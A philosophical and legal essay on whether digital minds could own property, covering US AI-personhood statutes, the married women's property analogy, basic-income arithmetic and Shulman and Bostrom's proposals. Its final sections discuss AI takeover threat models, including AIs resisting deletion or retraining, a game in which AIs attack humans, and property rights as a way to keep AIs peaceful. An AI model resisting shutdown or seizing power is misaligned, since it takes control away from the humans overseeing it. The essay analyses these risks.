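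Nozick's test becomes much harder to pass once digital minds start to work. If such a mind owns itself, a company that takes its earnings starts a new chain of title with a theft. The company might reply that it made the mind and that makers own what they make. But parents make children, and Locke rejected Filmer's claim that fathering children gives a man absolute power over them. A company does more of the making than any parent, so it may have a good claim to recover its costs, but it is hard to see how this claim could amount to owning the mind.

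### Who can own under present law

A company can own land, patents, other companies and AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems are now the property of the companies that create them. They propose giving AI systems the basic private law rights that companies have, for the sake of human safety.

According to Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, no court or jurisdiction has recognised an AI system as a legal person, with the possible exception of Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. The Saudi government never released documents to support the announcement, which was probably a publicity stunt. So an AI system cannot hold title even where no statute mentions AI.

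Several American states have passed statutes on AI personhood anyway. The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2022) denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects, but lets existing companies keep theirs. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) only defines "person" in the state's code to exclude artificial intelligence. Liebman notes that an earlier version would have denied personhood to corporations too.

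Utah's statute goes further by barring every court, legislature, local council and rule-making agency in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence (Utah Legislature, *Legal Personhood*, 2024, in force since 1 May 2024). It defines legal personhood to include the rights of "a person other than an individual", so a judge could not treat an AI system as a kind of company either. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has asked a court to strike the statute down, and its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the statute vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

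Tennessee joined these states in April 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, "person" in the Tennessee Code now excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and every type of machine. PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) reports that the Oklahoma House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March. A Senate committee approved it in April, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it got no further.

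The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is the measure that deals most directly with property. As introduced, it would stop AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to anything, including land, bank accounts and digital assets. Whatever an AI system generated or managed would go to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The developer, deployer and operator could be three different people. If a bakery uses an AI system that one firm built and another rents out, and the system designs a popular cake tin, all three could claim the design. The bill is not law, and in August 2026 the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* page listed only committee hearings for it.

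The bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, told News From The States that humans are made in God's image and machines are not. He also wants courts to be able to blame the human who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". The second concern is a good reason to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto a program with no money, but a weaker reason to stop the program from having money. Liebman observes that an AI system that had to pay damages would probably need the right to own property.

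The Regulatory Review complains that none of these measures has an expiry date or provides for scientific review, so they close the question permanently. That is an overstatement, because legislators can repeal their own statutes, but the article is right that the measures deny AI systems ownership without any procedure for finding out whether those systems have interests. It also says that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness on any leading theory, in which case the rule probably wrongs nobody yet.

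### The exclusion argument

If digital minds did exist, a conventionalist could challenge human wealth as follows.

1. A title has moral force only because of the system of property that confers it.
2. A system is unjust if it bars some beings from owning when their interest in owning is as strong as that of the beings it allows to own.
3. A system that barred digital minds from owning could be unjust in this way.
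4. So the titles it conferred would have less moral force, at least where the owners profited from the exclusion.

Conventionalists will disagree about how far the conclusion extends. Murphy and Nagel judge whole systems, so they might say that a serious injustice in one part is reason to review every title, though many would survive. Wendt would probably say that most titles remain in force, though weakened, until legislators reform the system. But his exception for slavery might apply, because a law that lets a company own a mind that can suffer looks uncomfortably similar to one that permits slavery. The exception would cancel the company's title to the mind but not to unrelated property such as office furniture.

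Hume would have rejected the second step. In *Of Justice*, he imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. On this view, a digital mind that its maker can switch off at will has no grounds to complain about property law. Hume then considered women, whom many nations had barred from owning property. He thought their charm and skill usually won them a share in men's rights anyway, but this gave little protection to an English wife whose husband had spent her wages.

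### Married women's property

At common law, a woman's money and movable goods became her husband's when she married, and so did whatever she earned afterwards. He also controlled her land and took the rent from it, though he could not sell it outright without her consent. Rich families used trusts to avoid these rules. An unmarried woman or a widow could own property on the same terms as a man.

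The Married Women's Property Act 1870 let a wife keep what she earned from then on, together with some savings and small inheritances. The 1882 Act, in force from the start of 1883, let women who married after that date keep everything they brought to the marriage or acquired later. Women who were already married kept whatever they acquired from that date.

Suppose a schoolteacher married in 1860 and earned £50 a year, all of which her husband saved. By 1870 he had £500. After the first Act he kept the £500 but no longer received the £50 a year, which he may well have relied on, perhaps to repay a debt. Yet people seldom call the Act an expropriation of husbands. The advantage he lost was unjust, whether one follows Locke or treats property as a convention. A follower of Locke will say that the wages were always hers because she did the work. A conventionalist cannot say that, but can say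 that no system that was fair to her would have given them to him.

The Married Women's Property Acts did not make the husband return the £500 to his wife. She had a reasonable claim to much of it, and a stronger claim than she had to money he had earned himself. She had no claim to the savings of the bachelor next door, because he had gained nothing from the law of marriage. Excluding wives from ownership was a serious injustice in English property law, but it did not make every English fortune suspect.

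A rule that bars digital minds from owning property casts doubt on the wealth of people who live off what those minds produce. It gives no reason to doubt the savings of a bricklayer who retired in 1995, because those savings do not depend on the rule.

### Where digital minds differ from wives

In 1870 Parliament knew that wives had interests, and the law already let the same women own property before marriage and as widows. We do not know whether an AI system is someone who can be wronged. In a survey cited by The Regulatory Review, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. If legislators wrongly deny ownership to a digital mind, its owner can take everything it earns. But letting a mindless program own property would set wealth aside for something that cannot enjoy it, and whoever controls the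 program would probably end up spending it.

A company could also design a digital mind that wants only to work for the company and would turn down wages. Even a husband who bullied his wife had not chosen her desires before she was born. Because the company would have chosen the mind's desires, the mind's contentment would be poor evidence that the company treats it fairly. But if the point of property is to let people pursue their projects, a mind whose projects require no possessions would lose little by having none. It would then matter more whether the company had been wrong to make such a mind.

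The company can add that the mind would not exist if investors had not expected to profit from its work, which no husband could say of his wife. This supports letting them recover what they spent, plus a return for the risk. If a mind cost £1,000,000 to make and earns £200,000 a year, it repays its cost in five years, ignoring interest. The company might reasonably keep the mind's earnings for several more years to cover projects that failed, but it would need a different argument to keep them for ever.

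The greatest practical difference between AI systems and the wives whom Parliament allowed to own property is that AI systems can be copied. Liebman warns that a programmer might one day create billions of sentient beings with a few keystrokes. Without rights, they might live mostly in servitude and suffering, but if they had rights while companies or governments controlled them, they could drain resources and, with votes, skew elections. He cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal to avoid the dilemma by stopping all research that could produce sentient AI.

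The threat that copying digital minds poses to human wealth depends on which right the copies have. Suppose 1,000 people own £50 million between them, and somebody makes 9,000 digital minds. If everyone is entitled to an equal share of all wealth, the humans keep only £5 million. If each digital mind is entitled only to what it earns, the humans keep all £50 million, though competition from the newcomers may reduce their wages. The Married Women's Property Acts of 1870 and 1882 gave wives the second kind of right. The comparison with wives is therefore a much stronger argument for letting digital minds earn and own property than for giving them a share of what humans already have.

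### Who gets what AI systems produce

Legislators and judges have to decide who owns what AI systems produce, even if those systems turn out not to be conscious. In 2025 an American appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an AI system cannot hold the copyright in a work it creates because it is not an "author". British legislators took a different approach in 1988, giving the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it. Under these rules, a picture made entirely by an AI system could earn someone royalties in Britain but not in the United States.

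Company structure also affects how much investors receive. OpenAI used to cap investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with any further profit going to a nonprofit. Suppose an investor put in $1 million and the company's profits would have given her a thousandfold return. The cap would limit her to $100 million instead of $1 billion, even though the AI systems do the same work and she took the same risk in both cases.

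The effects of these choices could last a very long time. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, discusses an argument from another blog, No Set Gauge, that AI could make the distribution of wealth permanent. If AI systems do all work, including founding and running businesses, nobody can get rich by working. If they also give everyone equally good investment advice, everyone earns the same return. Someone who starts with £1 million is then still 100 times richer than someone who starts with £10,000 after both fortunes grow a thousandfold, to £1 billion and £10 million.

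Before that point, shares in AI companies might rise far more than other investments. Families could then be rich for centuries because somebody held those shares during the decade when they rose. Governments might also redistribute less, because their power would no longer depend on an educated workforce that could demand some of the wealth.

Alexander gives several reasons to doubt that the distribution of wealth would stay fixed. He thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax the rich more heavily once the economy no longer needed rich people and those people might live forever. Rich people might also divide their fortunes among a great many children, though he expects some would not. He also imagines returns of about a thousandfold a year and a basic income of $50,000. Someone who started with nothing and invested half of her first payment would have $25 million a year later. A billionaire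 would by then have $1 trillion, 40,000 times as much, but the new investor would no longer be poor. The largest gap might eventually be between people who had been saving for a thousand years and people born recently. Alexander admits all of this is speculative, but his example shows that the distribution stays fixed only if nobody has new income to invest.

A follower of Nozick need not object to fortunes that depend on luck. On his view, someone who fairly bought shares with her own money is entitled to the gains, and so is the great-granddaughter who inherits them. But if human labour became worthless, a person without capital would have nothing to trade for food. She could easily be worse off than if the land had stayed open to everyone, and Nozick's proviso would then limit what the owners could charge her, as it limits what the owner of the last waterhole in a desert can charge.

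Conventionalists have more reason to object to how the gains from AI are divided among humans. To be justified, a system that gave nearly all those gains to whoever held certain shares in the 2020s would have to do more for people's prosperity and independence than systems that spread the gains more widely. Investors did take risks, and people may stop investing if legislators take away the rewards afterwards. These reasons justify a good return, but hardly a permanent upper class. The objection does not depend on any AI system being conscious, because the people such a system of property would treat unfairly are human.

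### Which holdings are open to doubt

By Nozick's test, the most doubtful holdings are land and fortunes that began with conquest, slavery or theft. What people have earned by their own work is less doubtful, though a piano teacher's fees may come from a pupil whose family got its money unjustly. These doubts could justify a great deal of redistribution among humans, but they give digital minds almost no claim to what humans owned before such minds existed.

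Under the conventional test, digital minds have a much weaker claim on ordinary savings and homes than do humans who have too little under the present rules. The worker with £52,000 in the bank got it under rules that wronged no digital mind, because none existed then. Creating one would not make her money illegitimate, although she might then owe something to the new minds, as she might to a refugee who arrived with nothing.

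Shares in AI companies are different, because part of their price reflects the expected future earnings of systems that cannot own property. Suppose a share is expected to pay £3 a year forever, all of it earned by AI systems, and sells for £100 because investors want a 3 per cent return. If legislators later let those systems keep a third of their earnings, the payment falls to £2 and the share price to about £67. If the systems are digital minds, the investor who loses £33 has about as good a complaint as a man who married in 1869 expecting to own his wife's wages, and lost that right when the Married Women's Property Act 1870 let her keep them. If the systems are not digital minds, legislators have taken a third of the investor's income from the share and benefited either nobody or whoever controls the systems.

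## What new property and tax rules could ask of humans

The investor lost £33 because legislators let AI systems keep some of their earnings. New rules could also cost people who own no such shares. Suppose Parliament raises income tax from next April to support digital minds that cannot pay for the computers they run on. The worker's take-home pay falls from £602 a week to £552, and she will probably say that the government is giving her money to machines. If Murphy and Nagel are right, the extra £50 would be no more hers than the £140 she already pays in tax.

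### From Murphy and Nagel to digital minds

Murphy and Nagel wrote about taxes among humans, and no published work seems to apply their theory to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom do not cite them. The following argument is therefore an inference from Murphy and Nagel's premises, and they might not accept it.

1. What justifies rules of property and tax is the interests they serve.
2. If digital minds existed, their interests would count too.
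3. So a legitimate system might give digital minds more than the present rules do.
4. People are entitled only to what a legitimate system would leave them.
5. So humans are not entitled to whatever they would have kept if the rules had never changed.
6. So rules that give digital minds more need not take from humans anything they own.

Many people who have never thought about digital minds already accept the first premise. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), for example, defends clear rules about who owns AI systems that act on their own. It argues that when ownership is unclear, people leave property idle, neglect it and cannot borrow against it. This argument appeals to interests, but only those of the humans around the system, and it concludes that the system should have an owner. So the argument for digital minds depends mostly on the second premise.

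That premise may apply to nobody at present. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical. Someone could also agree that they would matter morally but deny that a British tax system has to serve them, since it does little for foreigners much poorer than any Briton. But a digital mind running in Britain would differ from a foreigner abroad because British law would stop it from using other people's computers, much as the law stops Hale's man with no money from eating other people's food. A government that enforces such rules against a digital mind owes it some reason for them.

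The conclusion is worded "need not" because some new rules would take what humans own, such as one that seized the worker's £52,000 in savings. A new rule on next year's wages would not, because the law has not yet assigned those wages to anyone.

Even if we reject conventionalism, on the view Penner defends in *Misled by 'Property'*, she could own her whole wage and still owe part of it to digital minds.

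### Ordinary transfers

Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar conclusion without a theory of property. They accept that deontological theories often forbid redistributing other people's possessions, but point out that most people already accept welfare payments, equal votes and the freedom to have children. If digital minds had the same claims as humans under these principles, a great deal of money could move to them without anyone seizing a fortune.

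Votes might matter even more than payments. If every digital mind had a vote and digital minds outnumbered humans by 99 to 1, they could decide who receives benefits and rewrite property law. A believer in natural rights would say that no majority may vote away what people own. A conventionalist accepts that legislators make the rules of property, so she needs another reason to limit what this majority may do.

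In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers says he thinks deontology might protect human wealth less well than Shulman and Bostrom suppose. Contractualism, the view that moral rules are those that people could justify to one another, usually counts as deontological. Mathers knew of an article arguing that contractualism requires people to give away as much as utilitarianism does. He had not read it, but guessed that its argument would not cover super-beneficiaries, who are unlikely to die or suffer badly without our money.

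### A basic income for 100,000

Many people have proposed a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, in case AI puts humans out of work. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could soon exhaust such an income. They imagine an energy budget that could keep one human alive for a month or run ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the energy needed to keep one human alive would run 120 digital minds for the same length of time.

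Suppose it costs £10,000 a year to keep a human alive and about £83 to run a digital mind. A country has 1,000 humans and 99,000 digital minds, all with no income except what the government gives them. The government can spend £10 million a year, which would be exactly enough to support the humans if there were no digital minds. If it divides the money equally, everyone gets £100. That covers a digital mind's costs for the year with about £17 left over, but it keeps a human alive for less than four days.

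The government could divide the same budget in other ways.

| Rule | Each human gets | Each digital mind gets | Who has enough to live on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | £100 | £100 | All the digital minds |
| The same fraction of each one's needs | £5,479 | £46 | Nobody |
| Humans first | £10,000 | Nothing | All the humans |
| As many survivors as possible | £10,000 for 175 humans, nothing for the rest | £83 | All the digital minds and 175 humans |

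Mathers objects to the first rule. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people think this discriminates unfairly against the others. If humans need more than digital minds to survive, a government can probably pay them more for the same reason. This seems right, and it means that equal respect does not require equal payments. But paying everyone what they need would cost £18.25 million, and the government has £10 million. Mathers doubts that an adequate income for humans would be unaffordable, but if it is, his point about disability benefits does not help decide who should go without.

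The shortage might not arise. If each digital mind could earn £83 a year, it would not need the payment, and a benefit limited to those who cannot support themselves would leave enough for every human. Mathers also complains that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will be so cheap to run. The example depends on that low cost, because an equal payment of £100 would not sustain a digital mind that cost £150 to run.

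There is also a reason to put humans first when a shortage is temporary. A human who cannot afford food this year will die, whereas a digital mind that nobody can afford to run this year might be stored and resume in ten years, having missed only the events in between. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) similarly suggests preserving copies of early AI systems so that they can receive benefits later. However, companies may prefer to delete an old mind and run a newer one on the same hardware. Shulman and Bostrom think that a mind that could have lived for centuries but gets only weeks may have an especially strong claim to help, if dying young is a serious deprivation.

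### Wrongs that are not takings

Under the equal payment, the government has taken nothing from the humans, because they never owned the £10 million, and each has received £100 from it. But they will starve once that money runs out. So even if the conventionalist argument is sound, it shows only that new rules need not take what humans own, and the rules could still harm humans greatly or be unjust.

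The worker can therefore complain about losing the £50 without claiming that it was hers. She might say that she can no longer pay her rent, or that the government is taxing her to support minds that a company copied for its own profit. Conventionalists have to consider these complaints on their merits, as they would those of the digital minds.

Conventionalism does not settle how to weigh one set of complaints against the other. That requires a principle of distribution, and some popular ones are bad for humans. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) supposes that the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times her well-being. If the human has 100 units, each super-beneficiary has 10,000. Replacing the human with the ten super-beneficiaries raises total well-being from 100 to 100,000, and raises the average too.

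The version of prioritarianism Hong uses still favors replacing her, even though it gives extra weight to the worse off. It adds up the square roots of everyone's well-being, so her contribution is 10 and theirs is 1,000. If the step is repeated for every human, the best world has no humans in it. Hong finds that this conclusion does not follow on views that say an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. But these views avoid it by not ranking populations made up of different individuals, so they don't imply that a world without humans is worse either.

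Hong proposes counting the welfare of groups as well as individuals. He compares a nature reserve that would give 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each a year with a shopping centre that would wipe out the bears and give 1,000 people 1 unit each. The shopping centre would produce more total well-being, 1,000 units against 500, but many of us think building it would be worse. If humanity is a group whose welfare counts in this way, we have a reason to reserve some resources for it even when super-beneficiaries could make better use of them. But anyone who accepts this has to say which groups count, because a small and badly treated line of digital minds might have the same kind of claim.

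Hong's results concern which populations would be best. They don't show that a government should bring the best one about, and Murphy and Nagel don't have to claim that it should. In a passage quoted by Gordon, they say that people do not own one another, and that this belongs in an argument for property rules that give "due weight to individual freedom and responsibility". A woman who cannot keep a home or plan the next month has very little freedom, however much good her rent money would do elsewhere. A conventionalist can therefore insist that any legitimate system leave each human enough to run their own life. If digital minds also have lives to run, the conventionalist must insist on the same for them. At £83 a year each, this may not be expensive until there are very many of them.

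### What digital minds could not claim

Conventionalism also limits what digital minds could demand. Suppose a digital mind earns £200,000 a year designing drugs and Parliament taxes it at 60 per cent to pay for human pensions. It cannot object that the £120,000 taken in tax was already its own, because its pre-tax income depends on patent law, company law and the electricity grid, just as a human worker's depends on rules about employment and banking.

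A theory of natural property rights might serve such a mind better. If the mind owned itself, a follower of Nozick would have to say that it was entitled to everything its customers freely paid. Humans could do badly under that theory. Shulman and Bostrom argue that companies might keep making digital minds until wages fell to the cost of running one more, which in the example above would be £83 a year. A human with no savings could not live on that wage, and on Nozick's view she would have no claim to the earnings of the minds that had replaced her, unless his version of the Lockean proviso gave her one. On a conventionalist view, the state can tax those earnings. So people who hope to live by their labour, or by a state pension, may do worse under natural rights than under Murphy and Nagel's conventionalism.

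A conventionalist can still support legal rights for digital minds by pointing to the interests those rights protect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people hold property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them, because such rights could prevent massive injustice, though it warns that some rights would make it easier for digital people to take over. A conventionalist can also agree with Bostrom and Shulman that AI systems that greatly benefit others may be due some compensation. That would be a reason to design rules that reward them, but it would not settle how large the reward should be.

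### Equal status and unequal treatment

Anyone who favours humans in the tax system will have to explain why this isn't prejudice. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy, and they adopt two principles as a check. Substrate non-discrimination holds that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. Ontogeny non-discrimination holds the same for beings that differ only in how they came into existence. An exact digital copy of a woman's brain would therefore matter as much as she does, even though an engineer made it.

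These principles require less than their names suggest. Mathers points out that someone who believes only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the first principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. On that view, no computer would have the same conscious experience as a human, so the principle would never apply. A government that held this view could leave digital minds with nothing without violating the principle.

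Where the principles do apply, they concern moral status and allow different treatment. Bostrom and Shulman note that a doctor might give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient over an older one because the younger would benefit more, without thinking that the older one matters less. The government that pays humans £10,000 and digital minds £83 can similarly say that it doesn't think digital minds matter less. But the doctor's reason would favour digital minds once they could benefit more from the same money, so humans are safer relying on need than on benefit.

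Other reasons for favouring humans are less reliable. If shares of wealth should reflect bargaining power, humans can claim most of it only while they can switch digital minds off. Shulman and Bostrom think this view comes close to saying that might makes right. Another possible reason is that we owe more to members of our own community, as most states assume when they spend more on citizens than on foreigners. This might not always favour humans, because a digital mind that has run the local clinic for years may belong to our community more fully than a human on the other side of the world.

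### Limits on copying

Of the rules in the table, only the one that puts humans first would still work if digital minds could be copied freely, and only by giving digital minds nothing. Under equal payments, another 20,000 digital minds would reduce everyone's share to almost exactly £83, and any more would leave every digital mind short as well as humans. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction. Without them, the safety net might fail almost immediately among digital minds, though it would take a very long time to fail among humans.

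For humans, such limits would seem an outrageous interference with reproductive liberty. Shulman and Bostrom reply that they seem so partly because humans reproduce slowly. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, some would create far more children than they could support, and we would surely change the law. We might ration permits, or make parents deposit enough money to meet each child's needs. In the basic-income example, a deposit of about £2,800 invested at 3 per cent above inflation would support a digital mind indefinitely.

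The same test suggests a rule for elections. If a rich man could make 99 copies of himself, few people would think his household should have 100 votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that he might have to share his vote with the copies, so that he and each copy would have a hundredth of a vote.

This is a fair test of a rule because it asks humans to accept what they would impose on others. It works best for limits on creating new minds. If somebody breaks such a limit, the extra minds have done nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman would allow measures that restrict the political power of illegally made copies, to remove the incentive for making them. Letting those copies starve would be much harder to defend, and it would be fairer to make whoever created them pay for their upkeep.

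### The 99.99 per cent compromise

Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds might both do very well if neither side insisted on everything. They compare three policies. The first gives all resources to humans, the second gives all of them to super-beneficiaries, and the third gives 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being should find the third about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as the first, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger.

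They recommend making the third policy more likely and the other two less likely. This lets someone who is unsure which moral theory is true avoid a disastrous mistake, and it gives each of two sides that might otherwise fight nearly all it wants.

Mathers objects that the 90 per cent figure needs an argument that the paper does not give. He supposes that Shulman and Bostrom have diminishing returns in mind, meaning that another million pounds does little for somebody who already has everything she wants. But he notes that Bostrom had thought in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, that humans in such a world might find new and expensive ways to live much better.

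Mathers is right to press this, because the answer depends heavily on how well-being varies with income. Suppose digital minds make the economy a million times larger and the number of humans stays the same. If humans received all of its income, the average human would have a million times her present income. If they received 0.01 per cent, as under the compromise, she would have a hundred times. If well-being is the logarithm of income, every tenfold increase adds the same amount. She would get six such increases with all of the income and two under the compromise, so the compromise gives her only a third of the possible gain in well-being. For the compromise to give her 90 per cent of that gain, the economy would have to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰. If well-being is instead −1/*y*, where *y* is income, the compromise gives her 99 per cent of the possible gain after a millionfold increase.

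Humans might still accept the compromise on the less favourable assumption, because they would be a hundred times richer than they are now, and under the second policy they would be dead. But that wealth depends on growth that may never happen. If the economy grew only a thousandfold, 0.01 per cent of it would leave humans with a tenth of their present income, and the poorest would die. A floor set by what humans need is therefore a better guarantee than a fixed percentage.

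Bostrom and Shulman later proposed three such minimums, and thought the case for each was weaker than for the one before. The first is that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. The third is that humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction of all resources, perhaps 10 per cent, with a broad distribution. For eight billion people, the second minimum comes to 0.0008 per cent of all resources, less than a tenth of what the compromise would give them. The third is a thousand times what the compromise would give them. The broad distribution matters as much as the percentage, because if humanity's share went to a few families, everyone else would be no better off for it.

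The compromise would give digital minds 99.99 per cent of resources, but it may require humans to give up very little of what they own. Bostrom and Shulman expect most future resources to lie in outer space, and they think existing property arrangements do not provide a stable way to divide them. Digital minds could receive nearly all of these resources, including asteroids that nobody owns yet, while humans kept every house and savings account on Earth. Utilitarians who want the greatest total well-being should not mind, since they do not care where or when it occurs. If property is a legal convention, a rule assigning unclaimed resources to digital minds takes nothing from any human, though humans could still object if it gave them too little to live on.

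A division of resources may be harder to maintain than to make. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, and they ask whether it is wrong to design a mind so that it will agree to our terms. Many people would object if parents edited their children's genes to make them obedient. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds differ in two ways. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone, and in a well-designed mind, the chosen preferences need not suppress other desires. They do not claim to have settled the question, and they later accepted that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard.

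## The case for keeping human property secure alongside digital minds

If engineers can't reliably build digital minds that want to keep an agreement with humans, property law might help by giving those minds something to lose if they break it. Bentham argued that taking one group's property makes everyone else fear for their own, and digital minds that own property might share that fear. Someone who thinks property is only a convention can accept this argument, because it is about the consequences of breaking the convention.

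The argument applies to any AI system that pursues goals over long periods, whether or not it is a digital mind, because the argument depends on how the system behaves.

### Why the other states leave Alaska alone

In *The case for AI property rights*, a blog essay from late 2025, Assadi asks why the other 49 states do not expropriate Alaska. Excluding federal property, the state's property is worth about $1 trillion, or roughly $3,000 for each person in those 49 states. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks goodwill partly explains why they don't, but that fear matters more. If Alaska were expropriated, Texans would wonder who was next, and a restaurant owner who might soon lose her business would have little reason to clean the floors.

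Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. In a 2026 podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures cannot account for the whole collapse, but they surely made it worse.

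Assadi proposes that AI systems with lasting goals should be free to earn wages, make contracts and own things. An AI with savings would then be in the Texans' position. If AIs seized human property, each would have to ask whether a stronger group would do the same to it. Secure property would be a focal point, like the station clock, that owners could rely on without liking one another or being equally strong. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips might get more of them by working, investing and buying them than by starting a risky war.

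Under the proposal, some humans would still lose a property title they now hold. Companies could not own AIs that had the right to refuse work, although people would keep their land, savings and shares in the companies that make AIs. Assadi compares the change to the abolition of slavery, after which former slave owners kept their other property.

### Three arrangements that leave humans out

AIs that wanted secure property might coordinate on a rule that protected only some owners. Assadi considers three such rules.

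A single AI might come to own everything if it could quickly outgrow the rest of the economy. It would not need others to keep investing, and nobody would be left to learn from how it treated humans. Assadi estimates the chance of this using a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, for example, doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and peters out when it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent years, but that it would be lower if AIs had to improve themselves using a fixed stock of chips and data they produced themselves. He puts the chance of explosive progress at 5 to 10 per cent, and accepts that property rights would do little good if it happened.

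His case therefore rests on AIs gaining power gradually. He expects this because their skills are uneven: an AI can outdo nearly everyone at competitive programming and still struggle with tasks an ordinary employee finds easy. AIs and humans would then spend a long time working in the same firms under the same laws. By the time human labour was worthless, the AIs' wealth would depend on a property system inherited from humans.

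Under the second rule, only AIs with superhuman powers of coordination would have property. But AIs that could coordinate perfectly would not need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that they could, because even fully rational bargainers hide information and cannot always commit to keeping a promise. Two AIs might jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. He adds that large differences in sophistication do not usually lead to expropriation. Amazon does not take the stock of a man selling ice cream on the beach, though he probably could not explain how Amazon works. This example is only partly reassuring, because Amazon does not control the police and advanced AIs might.

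The third rule would protect AIs and exclude humans. Assadi points out that most of the obvious divisions between groups never lead to a war of extermination. He thinks denying AIs rights would make the division between AIs and humans more dangerous, because slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing of free people.

American history is harder for Assadi to explain. In the 1830s the United States took the Cherokees' land in Georgia and sent them west. Assadi calls this a mistake even in terms of American self-interest, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and later wars cost more. But fear of being next did not stop the white settlers who took over the land from farming it. Owners can feel quite safe when everyone knows which group is subject to expropriation. Assadi partly accepts this. He thinks expropriation is most likely if a distinct and very powerful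 society of AIs suddenly confronts humans, as Europeans confronted the Tasmanians, and less likely if many kinds of AI have grown up inside mixed organisations.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

In a 2026 Virginia Law Review article, Salib and Goldstein use game theory to reach a similar proposal. They treat humans as one player and AIs as the other. The AIs have goals that partly conflict with ours and some chance of escaping our control, but they could not be sure of winning a war. Under present law, a company may delete or retrain an AI at any time, and the state will back the company. The AI then has reason to resist, since it cannot achieve its goals once deleted, and humans who foresee this have reason to strike first.

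Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Salib and Goldstein assign payoffs to these choices and note that only the relationships between the numbers matter.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore the humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

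If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked.

Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that expects deletion has nothing to lose. A legal right against deletion might help a little. Suppose companies may still work their AIs hard but may not delete them, so that humans get 3,500 and obedient AIs get 1,500. The AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But the peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have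 to give the AIs more than 1,000 to keep them obedient, which would leave humans with less than 3,000. Humans would then do better to leave the AIs alone, and the unexploited AIs would do better to attack. The AIs might also expect humans to withdraw the right as soon as it became a burden.

Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Humans might trade computing power for a cancer cure, and each side would value what it received more than what it gave up. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to sue, but courts can enforce millions of small bargains. An AI also needs property rights to keep what it earns, and the right to sue anyone who takes or damages its property. A court can fine an AI that owns something, so these rights also make it possible to impose duties on AIs.

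Suppose, for illustration, that we add trade to the table. Peaceful trade brings each side another 500 a year for ten years, which raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 8,000, and an attack by either side ends all trade. Neither side now gains by attacking a peaceful partner, because an attack yields only 5,000. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better to fight for 1,000 than to stay peaceful and get nothing. In this version of the game, trade makes peace stable once both sides expect it, and the law has to help create that expectation.

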